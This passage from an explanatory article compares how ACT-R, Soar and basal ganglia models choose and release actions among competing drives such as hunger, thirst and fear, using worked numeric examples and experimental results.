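Noise also makes dithering more likely. If the better of two rules wins 80% of the time, it has only an 11% chance of winning ten times in a row, and ten selections take half a second. An agent that chose again between eating and drinking on every cycle would therefore rarely finish anything.

To avoid this problem, the agent can make the noisy choice once and write the result, such as "eat", into the goal buffer. The rules for drinking then stop matching, so noise can no longer trigger them. The goal stays until a rule replaces it.

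This persistence can be too strong. In the version Johnson examined, only rules that matched the current goal could fire, and they had complete control, including over when to give it up. If the goal was to eat, a rule for fleeing from predators could not match, even when a predator was close. Johnson concluded that ACT-R had difficulty modelling people who switch between tasks, interleave them or drop a goal partway through.

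Rules typically have a condition on the goal in the version that Salvucci and Taatgen describe, which suggests that a modeller can omit it. A fleeing rule without this condition could match whenever a predator appeared in the visual buffer. If the rule had a utility of 10 and competed with an eating rule at 5, ACT-R would choose it 99.9% of the time with *s* at 0.5. This could work as an alarm for a single danger, but it doesn't let the agent make progress on two goals at once.

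### Threaded cognition

Salvucci and Taatgen changed the goal buffer to hold several goals at once. Each goal produces a thread, which consists of the rules that fire and the work that modules do for that goal. Norman and Shallice needed a supervisory system to handle difficult combinations of activities, but Salvucci and Taatgen argued that people can often do without one. For example, someone can wash dishes while doing mental arithmetic the first time they try, before learning to coordinate the two.

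In the theory, a thread requests a module as soon as it needs it and the module is free, and releases it as soon as it has used the result. If rules from several threads are ready to fire, the thread that has gone longest without firing a rule goes first.

The table shows how this works when the circle task runs alongside a second task, in which the person hears a tone and says a number that depends on its pitch.

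| Time (ms) | Rule that fires | Modules at work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Identify the circle | Hearing detects the tone |
| 50–100 | Identify the tone | Vision identifies the circle |
| 100–135 | None | Vision identifies the circle, hearing identifies the tone |
| 135–185 | Press the finger | Hearing identifies the tone |
| 185–220 | None | The hand presses, hearing identifies the tone |
| 220–270 | Say the number | The hand presses |

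Rules are firing for 200 of the 270 milliseconds, but neither task delays the other, because they never need a rule at the same moment. Schumacher and colleagues found much the same in people, who were slower when they first did the two tasks together but showed no interference by the fifth day. In Salvucci and Taatgen's model, beginners are slow because both tasks keep retrieving memorised instructions from declarative memory, which can handle only one retrieval at a time. With practice, the instructions turn into rules, so the tasks no longer have to wait for declarative memory.

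Driving is a harder test. In a study by Alm and Nilsson, drivers followed a car that sometimes braked suddenly. Some also listened to sets of five sentences, said whether each one made sense and then recalled the last word of each. This task barely used the eyes or hands, but it delayed the drivers' braking by 0.56 seconds. When Salvucci and Taatgen ran a driving model and a sentence model as two threads, the simulated driver's braking was delayed by 0.54 seconds. They took the driving model from another of their simulations and did not adjust it to fit these results.

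The model was less accurate about the braking times themselves. People took about 1.6 seconds without the sentences and 2.2 seconds with them, while the model took 1.00 and 1.54. Salvucci and Taatgen could not explain the difference. The model did reproduce another finding, that the sentences had no significant effect on how well drivers stayed in their lane. Its average distance from the centre was 0.19 metres without the sentences and 0.18 with them. Rehearsing words in the sentence thread roughly doubled the time between steering adjustments, but they were still regular enough to keep the car in its lane.

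These results support the bottleneck. An architecture like EPIC, which doesn't limit how many rules can fire at once, would predict no slowdown here, because the two tasks hardly compete for eyes or hands. The results are weaker evidence that the thread that has waited longest should go first. Choosing between the threads at random would also give the driving thread about half the turns, so it would probably slow braking by a similar amount.

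### When one drive is urgent

Taking turns suits two tasks that matter equally, but drives can differ greatly in urgency. Suppose an agent has one thread for each drive, and a predator appears. The escape thread must fire four rules to recognise the predator, recall a hiding place, choose a direction and start running. It goes first because it has never fired a rule, but then it has to take turns. If *n* other threads always have a rule ready, the four rules take 50 × (4 + 3*n*) milliseconds, not counting the time the modules need.

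| Other threads with a rule always ready | Time for the four escape rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 ms |
| 1 | 350 ms |
| 2 | 500 ms |
| 5 | 950 ms |
| 9 | 1,550 ms |

This is the worst case, because a thread with no rule ready, such as one waiting for the agent to finish chewing, causes no delay. With two or three drives, the agent would usually lose less than half a second. But the delay grows with each drive the designer adds, and the policy gives slight thirst the same priority as a charging predator.

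Modules can cause longer delays. If the legs are carrying out a command that takes two seconds, the escape thread has to wait for them to finish. A study of drivers who dialled phone numbers by hand shows a similar problem. In Salvucci and Taatgen's model, the dialling thread needs vision to find and press the buttons, and it lets the driving thread steer only between blocks of three or four digits. Both the model and the drivers drifted from side to side more when dialling by hand. Dialling by voice had no significant effect on the drivers.

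Turn-taking works worst when two drives need the same module for opposite purposes. The agent from the earlier example could be halfway along its path, ten steps from both the food and the water, with a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 80. If it walked straight to the water, it would arrive with a water deficit of 90 and survive. But suppose it has an eating thread and a drinking thread, each with a rule that takes one step towards its own target whenever the legs are free. The eating thread takes a step towards the food. The drinking thread has then waited longer, so it takes a step back. The agent stays within one step of where it started and dies of thirst after 20 steps.

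The threads follow every rule of the theory, and each gets a fair share of turns. If a single command covered the whole walk, the agent would reach a destination, but its choice of where to go first would still not depend on which deficit was larger.

Salvucci and Taatgen designed their policy for tasks that people do at the same time, often over a few seconds or less, and did not present it as a way to rank drives. When one task needed priority, they added a rule from outside the policy. For example, in another of Schumacher's experiments, volunteers had to put the tone task first, and Salvucci and Taatgen modelled this by starting the circle thread only when the tone thread had reached its spoken response. They also allow for supervisory threads that could plan or prioritise in more complicated cases. Taatgen and Borst later helped extend the theory to cover longer periods of work on one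 task before switching, and how people resume a task after an interruption.

The same approach would save the thirsty agent. It could compare its deficits first and create a goal only for the drive that wins, so no eating thread would exist while the agent walked to the water. A rule for predators could still interrupt the walk. But threaded cognition only shares the modules among the agent's existing goals, so the modeller has to write the rules that compare the deficits and decide when to compare them again.

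## How does Soar choose, and what happens when its preferences conflict?

Soar chooses between operators, whereas ACT-R chooses between rules. Soar's rules propose, evaluate and apply the operators, and because the rules don't compete, all those that match can fire in parallel. If the rules' evaluations don't settle which operator to choose, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and tries to solve it.

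### One decision cycle

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) divides Soar's cycle into five phases. Suppose an agent has a food deficit of 60 and a water deficit of 50, and both food and water are within reach.

1. Input: perception places the two deficits in working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules fire in waves until nothing more changes. Typically, the first wave adds descriptions, such as "hungry" for a food deficit above 40. The second proposes eating and drinking. The third evaluates them, for instance by ranking eating above drinking because the food deficit is larger.
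3. Selection: a fixed decision procedure combines the evaluations and selects eating.
4. Application: the rules for eating fire and place a command to take a bite in the motor buffer.
5. Output: Soar sends the command to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

Soar withdraws the result of an elaboration, proposal or evaluation rule as soon as the rule's condition stops matching. For example, when the agent is no longer hungry, the proposal to eat disappears without any rule deleting it. What an application rule writes, however, stays in working memory until another rule removes it.

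Soar also reruns the decision procedure after each wave of application rules. If another operator is now preferred, Soar drops the current one and selects a replacement in the next selection phase. This keeps the agent responsive, but if a rule always favours the larger deficit, the agent will dither as it did on the path between food and water.

A designer can prevent this with an application rule, because the changes such rules make are lasting. When the agent starts to eat, the rule records that a meal is in progress. While that record exists, the evaluation rules rank eating above drinking unless the water deficit is at least 20 higher. Another rule has to delete the record when the meal ends, or the agent will go on favouring food.

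### Eight steps from preferences to a choice

Each evaluation rule produces a preference, which either rates one operator or compares two. Soar's manual lists eight steps for combining these preferences. An impasse occurs when Soar detects that it has failed to select or apply an operator, and the type of impasse depends on the step at which the procedure fails.

| Step | What Soar does | Possible impasse |
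|---|---|---|
| 1. Require | Selects an operator at once if it is the only one required and no rule prohibits it | Constraint failure, if rules require two operators, or require and prohibit the same one |
| 2. Acceptable | Lists the operators that rules have proposed | None |
| 3. Prohibit | Removes prohibited operators | None |
| 4. Reject | Removes rejected operators, then selects the remaining one if there is only one | No-change, if none remain |
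| 5. Better/worse | Removes every operator that is worse than another candidate, then selects the remaining one if there is only one | Conflict, if none remain |
| 6. Best | If any candidate is marked best, removes the others, then selects the remaining one if there is only one | None in practice |
| 7. Worst | Removes candidates marked worst, unless all of them are, then selects the remaining one if there is only one | None in practice |
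| 8. Indifferent | If all remaining candidates are indifferent to one another, picks one using a policy that the programmer sets | Tie, if they are not |

The manual also lists a no-change impasse after steps 6 and 7, but neither filter can remove the last candidate.

Suppose one rule marks fleeing as best and another ranks eating above fleeing. Eating wins, because step 5 removes fleeing before Soar looks for best preferences. Soar's developers call this counterintuitive, but they want knowledge about how two operators compare to outweigh knowledge about only one of them. A designer can use a require preference to make sure that the agent flees.

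### A hungry and thirsty agent

Suppose that rules propose eating and drinking but do not evaluate them. Both operators pass through the first seven steps, but nothing shows at step 8 that they are indifferent, so a tie impasse occurs. The programmer could avoid it by marking both as indifferent, and Soar would then pick one at random. Soar's *Planning and Learning*, a programming tutorial, recommends this only when the programmer knows that neither option is better. If nobody knows which is better, the agent can use the impasse to find out.

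Penn State's *What PREFERENCES are*, an introduction to an older version of Soar, includes an agent with an evaluation rule that ranks eating above drinking when its goal is to stop being hungry. If a matching rule for thirst ranks drinking above eating, each operator is worse than the other. Step 5 then removes both, which produces a conflict impasse.

Adding more rules of the same kind can't resolve this conflict, because Soar doesn't count how many rules support each preference. Even if ten rules ranked eating above drinking, a single rule ranking drinking above eating would still remove eating at step 5. The agent needs a preference that acts earlier, by requiring one operator or by rejecting or prohibiting the other. With three drives, a conflict can also arise when no two rules contradict each other. If eating is better than drinking, drinking is better than resting, and resting is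 better than eating, each is worse than one of the others.

A conflict between two urgent drives may also let a trivial one take control. Suppose a rule proposes grooming, and no rule compares grooming with eating or drinking. Under the manual's description of step 5, Soar removes eating and drinking and selects grooming. But the manual separately defines a conflict impasse to include any two operators that are each better than the other, which suggests that Soar would stop instead. A designer should test this case before relying on either reading.

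Soar applies prohibit preferences before it compares any candidates. If a predator is standing by the water and a rule prohibits drinking, step 3 removes drinking even if it has a numeric preference of 1,000. Soar then selects eating, the only candidate left.

Rejecting drinking would have had the same effect, but a require preference overrides a reject preference. Suppose another rule requires drinking once the water deficit passes 90. The agent then drinks despite the predator if the predator rule only rejects drinking, but reaches a constraint-failure impasse if the rule prohibits it. No further preference can resolve this impasse. The agent has to change the situation so that one of the two rules stops matching, for example by finding water somewhere else.

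Numeric preferences matter only when more than one candidate reaches step 8. Suppose a hunger rule gives eating 0.6, a rule about how exposed the food is gives eating −0.2, and a thirst rule gives drinking 0.3. Soar adds the numbers for each operator by default, but the programmer can set it to average them. Eating scores 0.4 if Soar adds and 0.2 if it averages, while drinking scores 0.3 either way. If Soar is set to choose greedily, always taking the highest score, it picks eating with sums and drinking with averages.

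According to *decide*, a Soar reference page, the default policy is softmax, which chooses at random with a bias towards higher values. Another policy, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the highest value but sometimes explores. A third uses the Boltzmann equation, in which a "temperature" sets the amount of randomness. Nason and Laird's *Soar-RL* gives this equation in the same form as ACT-R's equation for choosing rules. The table assumes that under softmax, an operator's chance of being chosen is proportional to its value.

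| Policy | Chance of eating if Soar adds | If Soar averages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax (default) | 57% | 40% |
| Epsilon-greedy, exploring 10% of the time | 95% | 5% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 25 (default) | 50.1% | 49.9% |

At the default temperature, the Boltzmann policy would make the agent's drives almost irrelevant unless the designer used much larger numbers.

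Softmax gives every candidate an equal chance if any value is zero or negative. A rule meant to discourage eating could therefore lower its total from 0.1 to −0.1 and raise its chance of being chosen from 25% to 50%.

Averaging can also lower an action's score when another rule favours it. If eating has a single preference of 0.6, a second rule that favours it by 0.1 lowers its average to 0.35. Adding the values avoids this, but it gives more influence to a drive that has more rules or uses a larger scale. Five hunger rules worth 0.1 each would outweigh a thirst rule worth 0.3.

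### Resolving an impasse in a substate

When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a separate workspace within working memory. The substate records the type of impasse, the operators involved and a link to the original state, called its superstate. The agent can propose, select and apply operators in the substate without disturbing the original problem. If it gets stuck again, Soar creates another substate below the first.

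In Soar's tutorial, the agent resolves ties by looking ahead. It evaluates each tied operator by copying the current situation, applying the operator to the copy and scoring the result. It then turns the scores into preferences among the tied operators.

Suppose food is 5 steps away in one direction and water is 10 steps away in the other. The food deficit is 60 and the water deficit is 75. As in the earlier example, each step adds 1 to both deficits, and the agent dies if either reaches 100.

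| Plan | Food/water on reaching the first source | After satisfying that need | On reaching the second source | Highest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat first | 65/80 | 0/80 | 15/95 | 95 |
| Drink first | 70/85 | 70/0 | 85/15 | 85 |

If the agent scores each plan by its highest deficit, the plan to drink first wins. The substate creates a preference that ranks drinking above eating, which breaks the tie. Soar then selects drinking and deletes the substate. In a conflict impasse, this preference would not have been enough, and the substate would have had to reject eating.

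The designer still has to supply the score. If the agent scored plans by how soon they satisfied one of its needs, it would eat first, because the food is only 5 steps away. Soar lets the agent weigh its drives against each other, but it doesn't determine how much hunger counts relative to thirst.

Looking ahead takes time, and a predator may arrive while the agent is still thinking. Soar continues to update the top-level state while it works in a substate. If an update triggers a rule that requires fleeing, Soar selects fleeing and discards the unfinished comparison. Laird adds that an agent can monitor how long it has deliberated and make a rough or even random choice if it is running out of time.

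The information behind a decision can also change. Soar's manual gives the example of a robot that decides to travel a long way partly because it has plenty of power. If its power then fails and nothing updates the decision, the robot carries on as if it still had plenty. To prevent this, Soar records which facts in higher states each substate's lasting results depend on. If one of those facts changes, Soar deletes the substate and starts again.

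If an agent's deficits rise at every step and its lasting intermediate results depend on their exact values, this protection would restart its deliberation each time, and it might never finish. The designer could have the substate test a broader description from the superstate, such as "very thirsty", which changes less often. The agent would then finish its deliberation, but it couldn't distinguish between deficits of 75 and 90.

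Substates also let an agent carry out a complex activity. Suppose it selects the operator "drink" while the water is still some distance away. No rule can carry this out in one step, so the operator stays selected and Soar reaches an operator no-change impasse. In the resulting substate, the agent selects smaller operators, such as walking and lowering its head. "Drink" can remain selected throughout, which gives the agent some persistence. If the higher-level preferences change, however, Soar can still drop "drink" and all the steps below it.

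### When a compromise becomes a habit

Soar can learn from a substate through chunking, which turns the reasoning there into a new rule. When the substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and finds the superstate facts they relied on. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The next time the conditions match, the rule supplies the preference immediately, so Soar avoids the impasse and doesn't need to look ahead.

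This saves time, but nothing then prompts the agent to reconsider its choice. Suppose the agent had broken its tie more quickly, by choosing to drink only because its water deficit was larger. Chunking could then produce a rule that ranks drinking above eating whenever the water deficit is larger. The rule would not include distance, because the agent never considered it.

Later, the agent has a food deficit of 70 and a water deficit of 74. Food is 5 steps ahead, and water is 20 steps beyond the food. If the agent ate on the way, it would reach the water with a food deficit of 20 and a water deficit of 99, and survive. The learned rule makes it walk past the food. It reaches the water with a food deficit of 95 and a water deficit of 99, drinks, and starves five steps into the walk back. Looking ahead would have shown that only eating first could save it, but the learned rule prevented the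 impasse that would have triggered the lookahead.

According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that new rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that doesn't help if the reasoning left something out. The summary of a substate can also be too general, according to the manual, because Soar omits the condition when the reasoning relied on something being absent from the substate itself. For example, if an agent chose to drink because its imagined walk to the water included no predator, the resulting rule could also apply when there is a predator.

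A rule can also be too narrow. A rule learned from the exact deficits and distances in the look-ahead would probably match few later situations. The designer therefore has to decide both which facts the substate should use and how to weigh them.

Soar does not use chunking when the decisions in a substate depended on numeric preferences, because the same situation might lead to a different result on another occasion. An agent that reached a compromise by a weighted random choice would therefore have to choose again each time the situation arose, instead of forming a habit.

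### Learning numeric preferences from reward

Soar can also learn by adjusting the numbers themselves. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of its manual, defines an RL rule as one that tests for a proposed operator and gives it a single fixed number. The sum of an operator's numeric preferences is its Q-value, an estimate of the reward that will follow from selecting it. After the agent has selected another operator, Soar calculates

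δ = α(*r* + γ*Q*′ − *Q*)

where *Q* is the Q-value of the first operator, *Q*′ is the Q-value of the next one, and *r* is the reward received in between. As in ACT-R, α is the learning rate, while γ discounts the future. Soar divides δ equally among the RL rules that contributed to *Q*.

Suppose the rules in the earlier example are RL rules, and the agent eats with a Q-value of 0.4. It receives a reward of 1 and next chooses to drink, with a Q-value of 0.3. With Soar's default settings of α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, δ is 0.3 × (1 + 0.27 − 0.4), or 0.261. Soar splits this equally between the two rules for eating, so the hunger rule rises from 0.6 to about 0.73 and the exposure rule from −0.2 to about −0.07. After a second meal under the same conditions, they reach about 0.82 and 0.02, so the exposure rule, which had counted against eating in the open, now counts slightly in favor of it.

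Meals in sheltered places would help separate the two effects, because only the hunger rule would match there. But the exposure rule would still fade if the agent never met a predator in the open. A prohibit preference does not fade this way. Laird points out that reinforcement learning influences a choice only when the other preferences are insufficient, so an agent need not depend on it to avoid danger.

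The same order of priority makes some bad habits hard to unlearn. If chunking produces a rule that ranks drinking above eating, step 5 removes eating before Soar considers any Q-value, so reward alone cannot reverse that choice. Chunking can also create an RL rule, whose number initially comes from the substate and then changes with experience. It is therefore better for the substate to produce numbers when the designer expects the agent's first compromises to be poor.

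Soar can adjust a rule's numeric preference through reinforcement learning (RL) only if the number is a constant in the rule. If a rule copied the agent's current hunger, say 0.6, into a preference for eating, Soar could not adjust it through learning, but the preference would change immediately with hunger, avoiding the lag in ACT-R's utilities. A designer could combine both kinds of rule, using a copying rule for the drive's current strength and an RL rule for a learned correction.

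Rewards come from rules that place numbers in working memory. Soar adds multiple rewards together, so a reward of 1 for food and a penalty of 0.2 for an injury become a reward of 0.8. A rule can label each reward with its source, but the learning mechanism ignores the label. Soar also counts a reward on every cycle that it remains in working memory. If a rule gave the agent a reward for having a full stomach, Soar would keep counting it until the agent became hungry again, while a reward for a single sip might count only once. Standard Soar has no built-in rewards, although an experimental version derived them from emotional appraisals.

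Nason and Laird tested reinforcement learning in a game in which an agent moves around a board eating two kinds of food, worth 10 and 5 points. One version learned a value for each kind of square the agent could step onto: 50.12 for the better food, 29.38 for the ordinary food and 5.66 for an empty square. It then performed identically to an agent with a hand-written ranking of the three. Another version also considered the squares it could reach on its second move, and did slightly but consistently better. It needed 56 more rules. Because it added values from separate rules, it didn't have to learn a rule for each of the 168 combinations.

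Another experiment used the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. After 500 attempts, the agent usually succeeded, and it learned considerably faster when a symbolic preference discouraged it from reversing its last move. These experiments show that Soar can learn useful values and combine them with fixed symbolic preferences. Neither experiment gave the agent separate needs that rose and fell, so they do not show how well it would learn to balance needs such as hunger and thirst.

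### How Soar compares with ACT-R

Soar's main advantage for an agent with several drives is that it represents whether an action is possible separately from whether it is desirable. In ACT-R, a single rule's condition and utility have to cover both. Nason and Laird argued that ACT-R agents might therefore have trouble learning when they have several goals or their goals change, whereas a Soar operator can have separate evaluation rules for each goal. They were discussing an older version of ACT-R, but the newer one still doesn't combine evaluations from several rules when choosing an action.

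Soar can stop and deliberate, whereas ACT-R always selects one of the matching rules, even when their utilities are almost equal. Johnson thought this difference was smaller than it looked, because an ACT-R model can begin an unfamiliar task by retrieving descriptions of possible actions and reasoning about them. He also found that ACT-R's method had better support from experiments on people, and that the 1996 version of Soar had difficulty modelling how people spread their choices over several options. Soar's developers later added numeric preferences, which partly address this difficulty.

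Soar also forms habits faster than ACT-R. In his comparison of the two architectures, Laird explains that ACT-R creates new rules by merging pairs of rules that fire in sequence. Each new rule starts with a low utility, and the model has to learn it several times before it replaces the original pair. Soar can use a new rule after learning it once. ACT-R is therefore less likely to turn a single compromise between hunger and thirst into a habit. Laird reports that when researchers tried to model human learning closely in Soar, they had to change it to require repetition too.

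According to Laird, Soar's rules can't read Q-values or change them directly, just as ACT-R's rules can't read utilities or change them directly. A Soar agent can therefore reason about its hunger if its food deficit is in working memory, but it can't look up how strongly its experience has inclined it to eat. In the earlier example, the agent could know that it had proposed both eating and drinking, but not that their Q-values were 0.4 and 0.3. If an impasse arose, it could also know that its preferences had failed to settle the choice. An ACT-R agent couldn't know even that, because no buffer contains information about how the selection of a rule went.

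An agent can partly get around this limit by observing its own behaviour. Soar's episodic memory records the top-level state after every decision, so an agent could look back at times when it was equally hungry and thirsty. If it had eaten first in 80 out of 100 cases, it could infer that it was inclined towards food. This would take many decisions, and the inclination might have changed in the meantime.

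A rule in Soar can reject eating whatever its Q-value, or create a reward that changes the Q-value later. An agent that noticed its bias towards food could use either method to correct the bias. The person running Soar can also force it to select any proposed operator, regardless of the preferences for that operator.

Laird suggests that future architectures might let rules read metadata, such as utilities, but not change it. An agent could then notice that eating had a high utility even though its food deficit was only 5, and drink instead. It would first need to know, or learn, what the utility meant. Laird considers write access more problematic because it would interfere with the processes that calculate the metadata. If an agent could set the utility of eating to any value, that utility would no longer be a reliable record of the reward from eating.

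## How can releasing an action be separated from choosing it?

Soar selects an operator in one phase and applies it in the next, but nothing holds the operator back in between. ACT-R leaves even less of a gap, because the winning rule sends its command straight to the hands or eyes. Animals seem to have an extra step, in which the brain can prepare a movement and hold it until a separate signal releases it.

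"Choosing" can therefore cover four jobs. For the agent on the path between food and water, proposing produces the candidates, a walk to the food and a walk to the water. Ranking compares their saliences. Selecting commits the agent to one candidate, usually the highest-ranked, although in ACT-R noise sometimes changes which one is selected. Releasing lets the command reach the legs. If a designer merges selecting and releasing, the agent can't prepare an action before it is time to act, or abandon a selected action before starting it.

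According to the blog post *Cognitive Control*, neurons in the premotor cortex fire in a pattern that represents a movement before the person makes it. At first they fire too weakly to set off the motor cortex, so the person can consider the action without doing it. The basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, create the barrier that this firing must overcome to start the movement.

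### Holding back every action except one

Redgrave and colleagues proposed that the basal ganglia are the vertebrate brain's central selector. In their model, the systems for feeding, drinking and escape each connect directly to the brain areas that control movement. A branch of each connection carries a copy of the signal to the basal ganglia, where the signal's overall strength could serve as the salience.

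The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the movement areas, which blocks all the direct lines. To release an action, the basal ganglia silence only the output neurons for that action, which lets through the command already on its direct line. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition.

Two signals control the output neurons. The striatum, the main input structure, sends focused inhibition to the output neurons for one action, which releases that action. The subthalamic nucleus sends diffuse excitation to the output neurons for all actions, which blocks those actions more strongly. Together, the two signals can release the winning action while blocking the others more strongly than before the competition began. The diffuse signal arrives first, and Redgrave and colleagues suggest that it briefly interrupts whatever the animal is doing, which makes it easier for a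 new action to take over.

Experiments on rats fit this account. When researchers used drugs to remove the constant inhibition from one movement area, the rats could not resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if possible, biting it. When damage prevents the inhibition from lifting at all, an animal stops moving, and only very salient stimuli can make it move again.

The biting rats still coordinated their heads and mouths well, although the basal ganglia were no longer sending that area start or stop signals. Other circuits must therefore have coordinated the bite. This supports treating release as a separate function, at least for that movement. Redgrave and colleagues expected other parts of the brain to settle many smaller conflicts, and did not claim that all selection happens in the basal ganglia.

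### A toy gate

A toy gate, much simpler than any serious model of the basal ganglia, shows how the two signals interact. The inhibition of action *i* is

max(0, 0.2 + 0.3*S* − *d*·*s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the action's salience and *S* is the sum of all the saliences. The 0.2 is the constant inhibition, 0.3*S* is the diffuse excitation of the output neurons, and *d*·*s*ᵢ is the focused signal that counteracts both. The gate releases an action if its inhibition is below 0.05.

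Suppose feeding has a salience of 0.6, drinking 0.5 and grooming 0.1, so *S* is 1.2. Before the focused signal acts, each action has an inhibition of 0.2 + 0.36, or 0.56.

| *d* | Inhibition of feeding | Of drinking | Of grooming | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.48 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.46 | Feeding |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | Feeding and drinking |

Feeding ranks highest in every row, and only the release changes. Despite this ranking, an agent with *d* at 0.8 does nothing, while one with *d* at 1.2 sends its legs two sets of commands.

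When *d* is 1, the diffuse signal stops the gate from releasing drinking along with feeding. Without it, the inhibition of drinking would fall to 0, and the gate would release both. A stronger need can also make up for a weak focused signal. If hunger raised the salience of feeding to 0.8, the gate would release feeding even with *d* at 0.8, much as a very salient stimulus can rouse an animal that has stopped moving.

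In the toy model, however, several trivial drives could together stop a hungry agent from eating. If the agent had four more minor activities, each with a salience of 0.1, *S* would rise to 1.6 and the inhibition of feeding to 0.08 with *d* at 1. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller model in which another structure, the globus pallidus, adjusts the inhibition to the number of competitors.

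### A robot with too little or too much dopamine

Prescott and colleagues used that model to control a small tabletop robot with a gripper. The task imitates the behavior of a hungry rat in an open arena, which first keeps to the walls and later fetches food from the middle to eat in a sheltered spot. The robot's fear drive declined with time in the arena, and its hunger drive grew until the robot dropped a foil-covered cylinder in a lit corner.

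The robot had five actions: looking for a wall, following a wall, looking for a cylinder, picking one up and putting one down. The salience of each action was a weighted sum of what the robot sensed, its two drives and a bonus for the action already in control. The researchers set the weights by hand.

Unlike the toy, the robot's gate could open partway. Each action's gate opened by

1 − (current inhibition / inhibition at rest)

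limited to the range from 0 to 1. The robot multiplied each action's motor command by this number and added up the results. Applied to the toy gate, where the inhibition at rest is 0.2, the formula reveals problems that the release threshold hides. With *d* at 1, feeding is fully open, but drinking is 70% open. With *d* at 0.8, feeding is 60% open and drinking 20%, so the agent would move weakly instead of standing still.

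The researchers varied the simulated level of dopamine, a chemical messenger that affects two pathways out of the striatum. The direct pathway lifts inhibition from an action, and the indirect pathway increases it. The model represented the dopamine level as a number λ, multiplying the input to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and the input to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ. A higher λ therefore made release easier, as a higher *d* does in the toy.

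With λ at 0.20, the robot behaved sensibly. In one run it found a wall and followed it, then began looking for cylinders after about 50 seconds, as its fear declined and its hunger grew. When neither drive was strong, it sat still, which it could not have done if it had always released the highest bid.

The main experiment used five two-minute trials at each of 18 levels of λ. A trial counted as a success if the robot found and followed a wall and later delivered a cylinder to a lit corner.

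| λ | Outcome of the first five trials at each level | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.12 | All failed | Slow or absent movement, actions that stopped too early |
| 0.15 and 0.18 | Mixed | Gripper arm left down after grasping a cylinder |
| 0.20 to 0.28 | All 30 succeeded | None |
| 0.31 to 0.43 | Mixed, except that all succeeded at 0.37 | Interference from losing actions |
| 0.46 | All failed | Failure to grasp a cylinder |

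At the lowest level, the robot stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial although its drives were strong enough to make it move. At 0.12, it left its arm down after grasping a cylinder in 80% of trials. It then detected its own arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until time ran out.

Stronger drives helped the robot succeed when dopamine was low and hindered it when dopamine was high. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot first tried to pick up a cylinder after an average of 67 seconds in successful trials and 52 seconds in failed ones. The extra time let hunger build up, which raised the salience of picking up the cylinder. At 0.40 and 0.43, successful robots found a cylinder after 37 seconds and unsuccessful ones after 63, when greater hunger had raised the saliences further.

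The researchers ran 90 more trials with a filter that opened the winner's gate fully and shut the others. At high dopamine levels, robots with the filter switched from avoidance to foraging after 45 seconds on average, while those without it switched after 32. At dopamine levels of 0.40 and 0.43, robots without the filter needed 21 bouts of behaviour to complete one round of avoidance and foraging, compared with 9 for robots with it and a minimum of 7.

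The filter changed only the release, so a leaky gate must have caused most of the extra switching. While the robot followed a wall, part of the command to look for cylinders leaked through and pushed it off course. Once it lost contact with the wall, wall-following became less salient and looking for cylinders took over. The error in release changed what the robot sensed, which changed the next ranking of actions.

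These results come from one task with few trials per level, and the preprint had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared. They describe one model and don't establish that dopamine works this way in animals. The comparison with the filter is still persuasive as an engineering test, because both groups of robots used the same ranking mechanism.

### Does the brain's gate work like a switch?

Neuroscientists disagree about the roles of the direct and indirect pathways. In the older "Go/No-go" account, the direct pathway promotes an action and the indirect pathway suppresses it. In the "Co-activation" account, the direct pathway promotes the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors.

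Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, tested both accounts in mice. Two levers retracted for 2 or 8 seconds, and the mouse then had to press the left lever if the wait had been 2 seconds or the right lever if it had been 8. Trained mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time. During the 8-second wait, they stayed near the left lever at first and crossed to the right after about four seconds.

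The researchers recorded from 261 neurons in an output structure of the basal ganglia. In correct long trials, 211 of them changed their firing. About half of these fired less and less during the wait, and about a quarter fired more and more. The difference between the two groups had a correlation of 0.98 with how often mice chose the right lever after waits of different lengths. When the researchers swapped the levers, the same neurons reversed their patterns, so the neurons were not simply measuring time.

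The output therefore shifted gradually, over several seconds, before the mice could press either lever. This is hard to reconcile with a gate that stays shut until the moment of action. But the mice were walking from one lever to the other during this time, so the output may have been releasing those movements.

Neither account of the two pathways explained all the results. Suppressing the indirect pathway with light improved the mice's choices, as Go/No-go predicts, but destroying it made them worse, as Co-activation predicts. Li and Jin proposed that the indirect pathway contains two circuits with opposite effects on the output. According to the journal's assessment, existing models could not explain the findings, but direct evidence for the additional circuit was still lacking.

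Other work also complicates the idea that starting and stopping have separate controls. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* (Dunovan and Verstynen, 2016) describes mice that had grown extra connections from the direct pathway into the indirect one. Stimulating the direct pathway in these mice suppressed movement instead of promoting it. In a simulation by Suryanarayana, Hellgren Kotaleski and colleagues (2018), part of the globus pallidus acted as a control hub, influencing both the striatum and the output.

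The disagreement affects ACT-R, because researchers often identify its process for choosing among rules with the basal ganglia. In *A Biologically Plausible Action Selection System for Cognitive Architectures* (2018), Stocco objected that this comparison overlooks the competition between the basal ganglia's two pathways. He found that ACT-R's standard mechanism could not reproduce how Parkinson's disease and genetic differences in dopamine receptors affect people's decisions.

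An invented example shows what a single utility can leave out. Eating has 8 points in favour and 3 against, perhaps because the food is in the open, while resting has 5 in favour and none against. Both have a net value of 5. In this example, high dopamine raises the points in favour by 20% and lowers those against by 20%, and low dopamine does the reverse.

| Dopamine | Eating | Resting |
|---|---|---|
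| Normal | 5 | 5 |
| High | 9.6 − 2.4 = 7.2 | 6 |
| Low | 6.4 − 3.6 = 2.8 | 4 |

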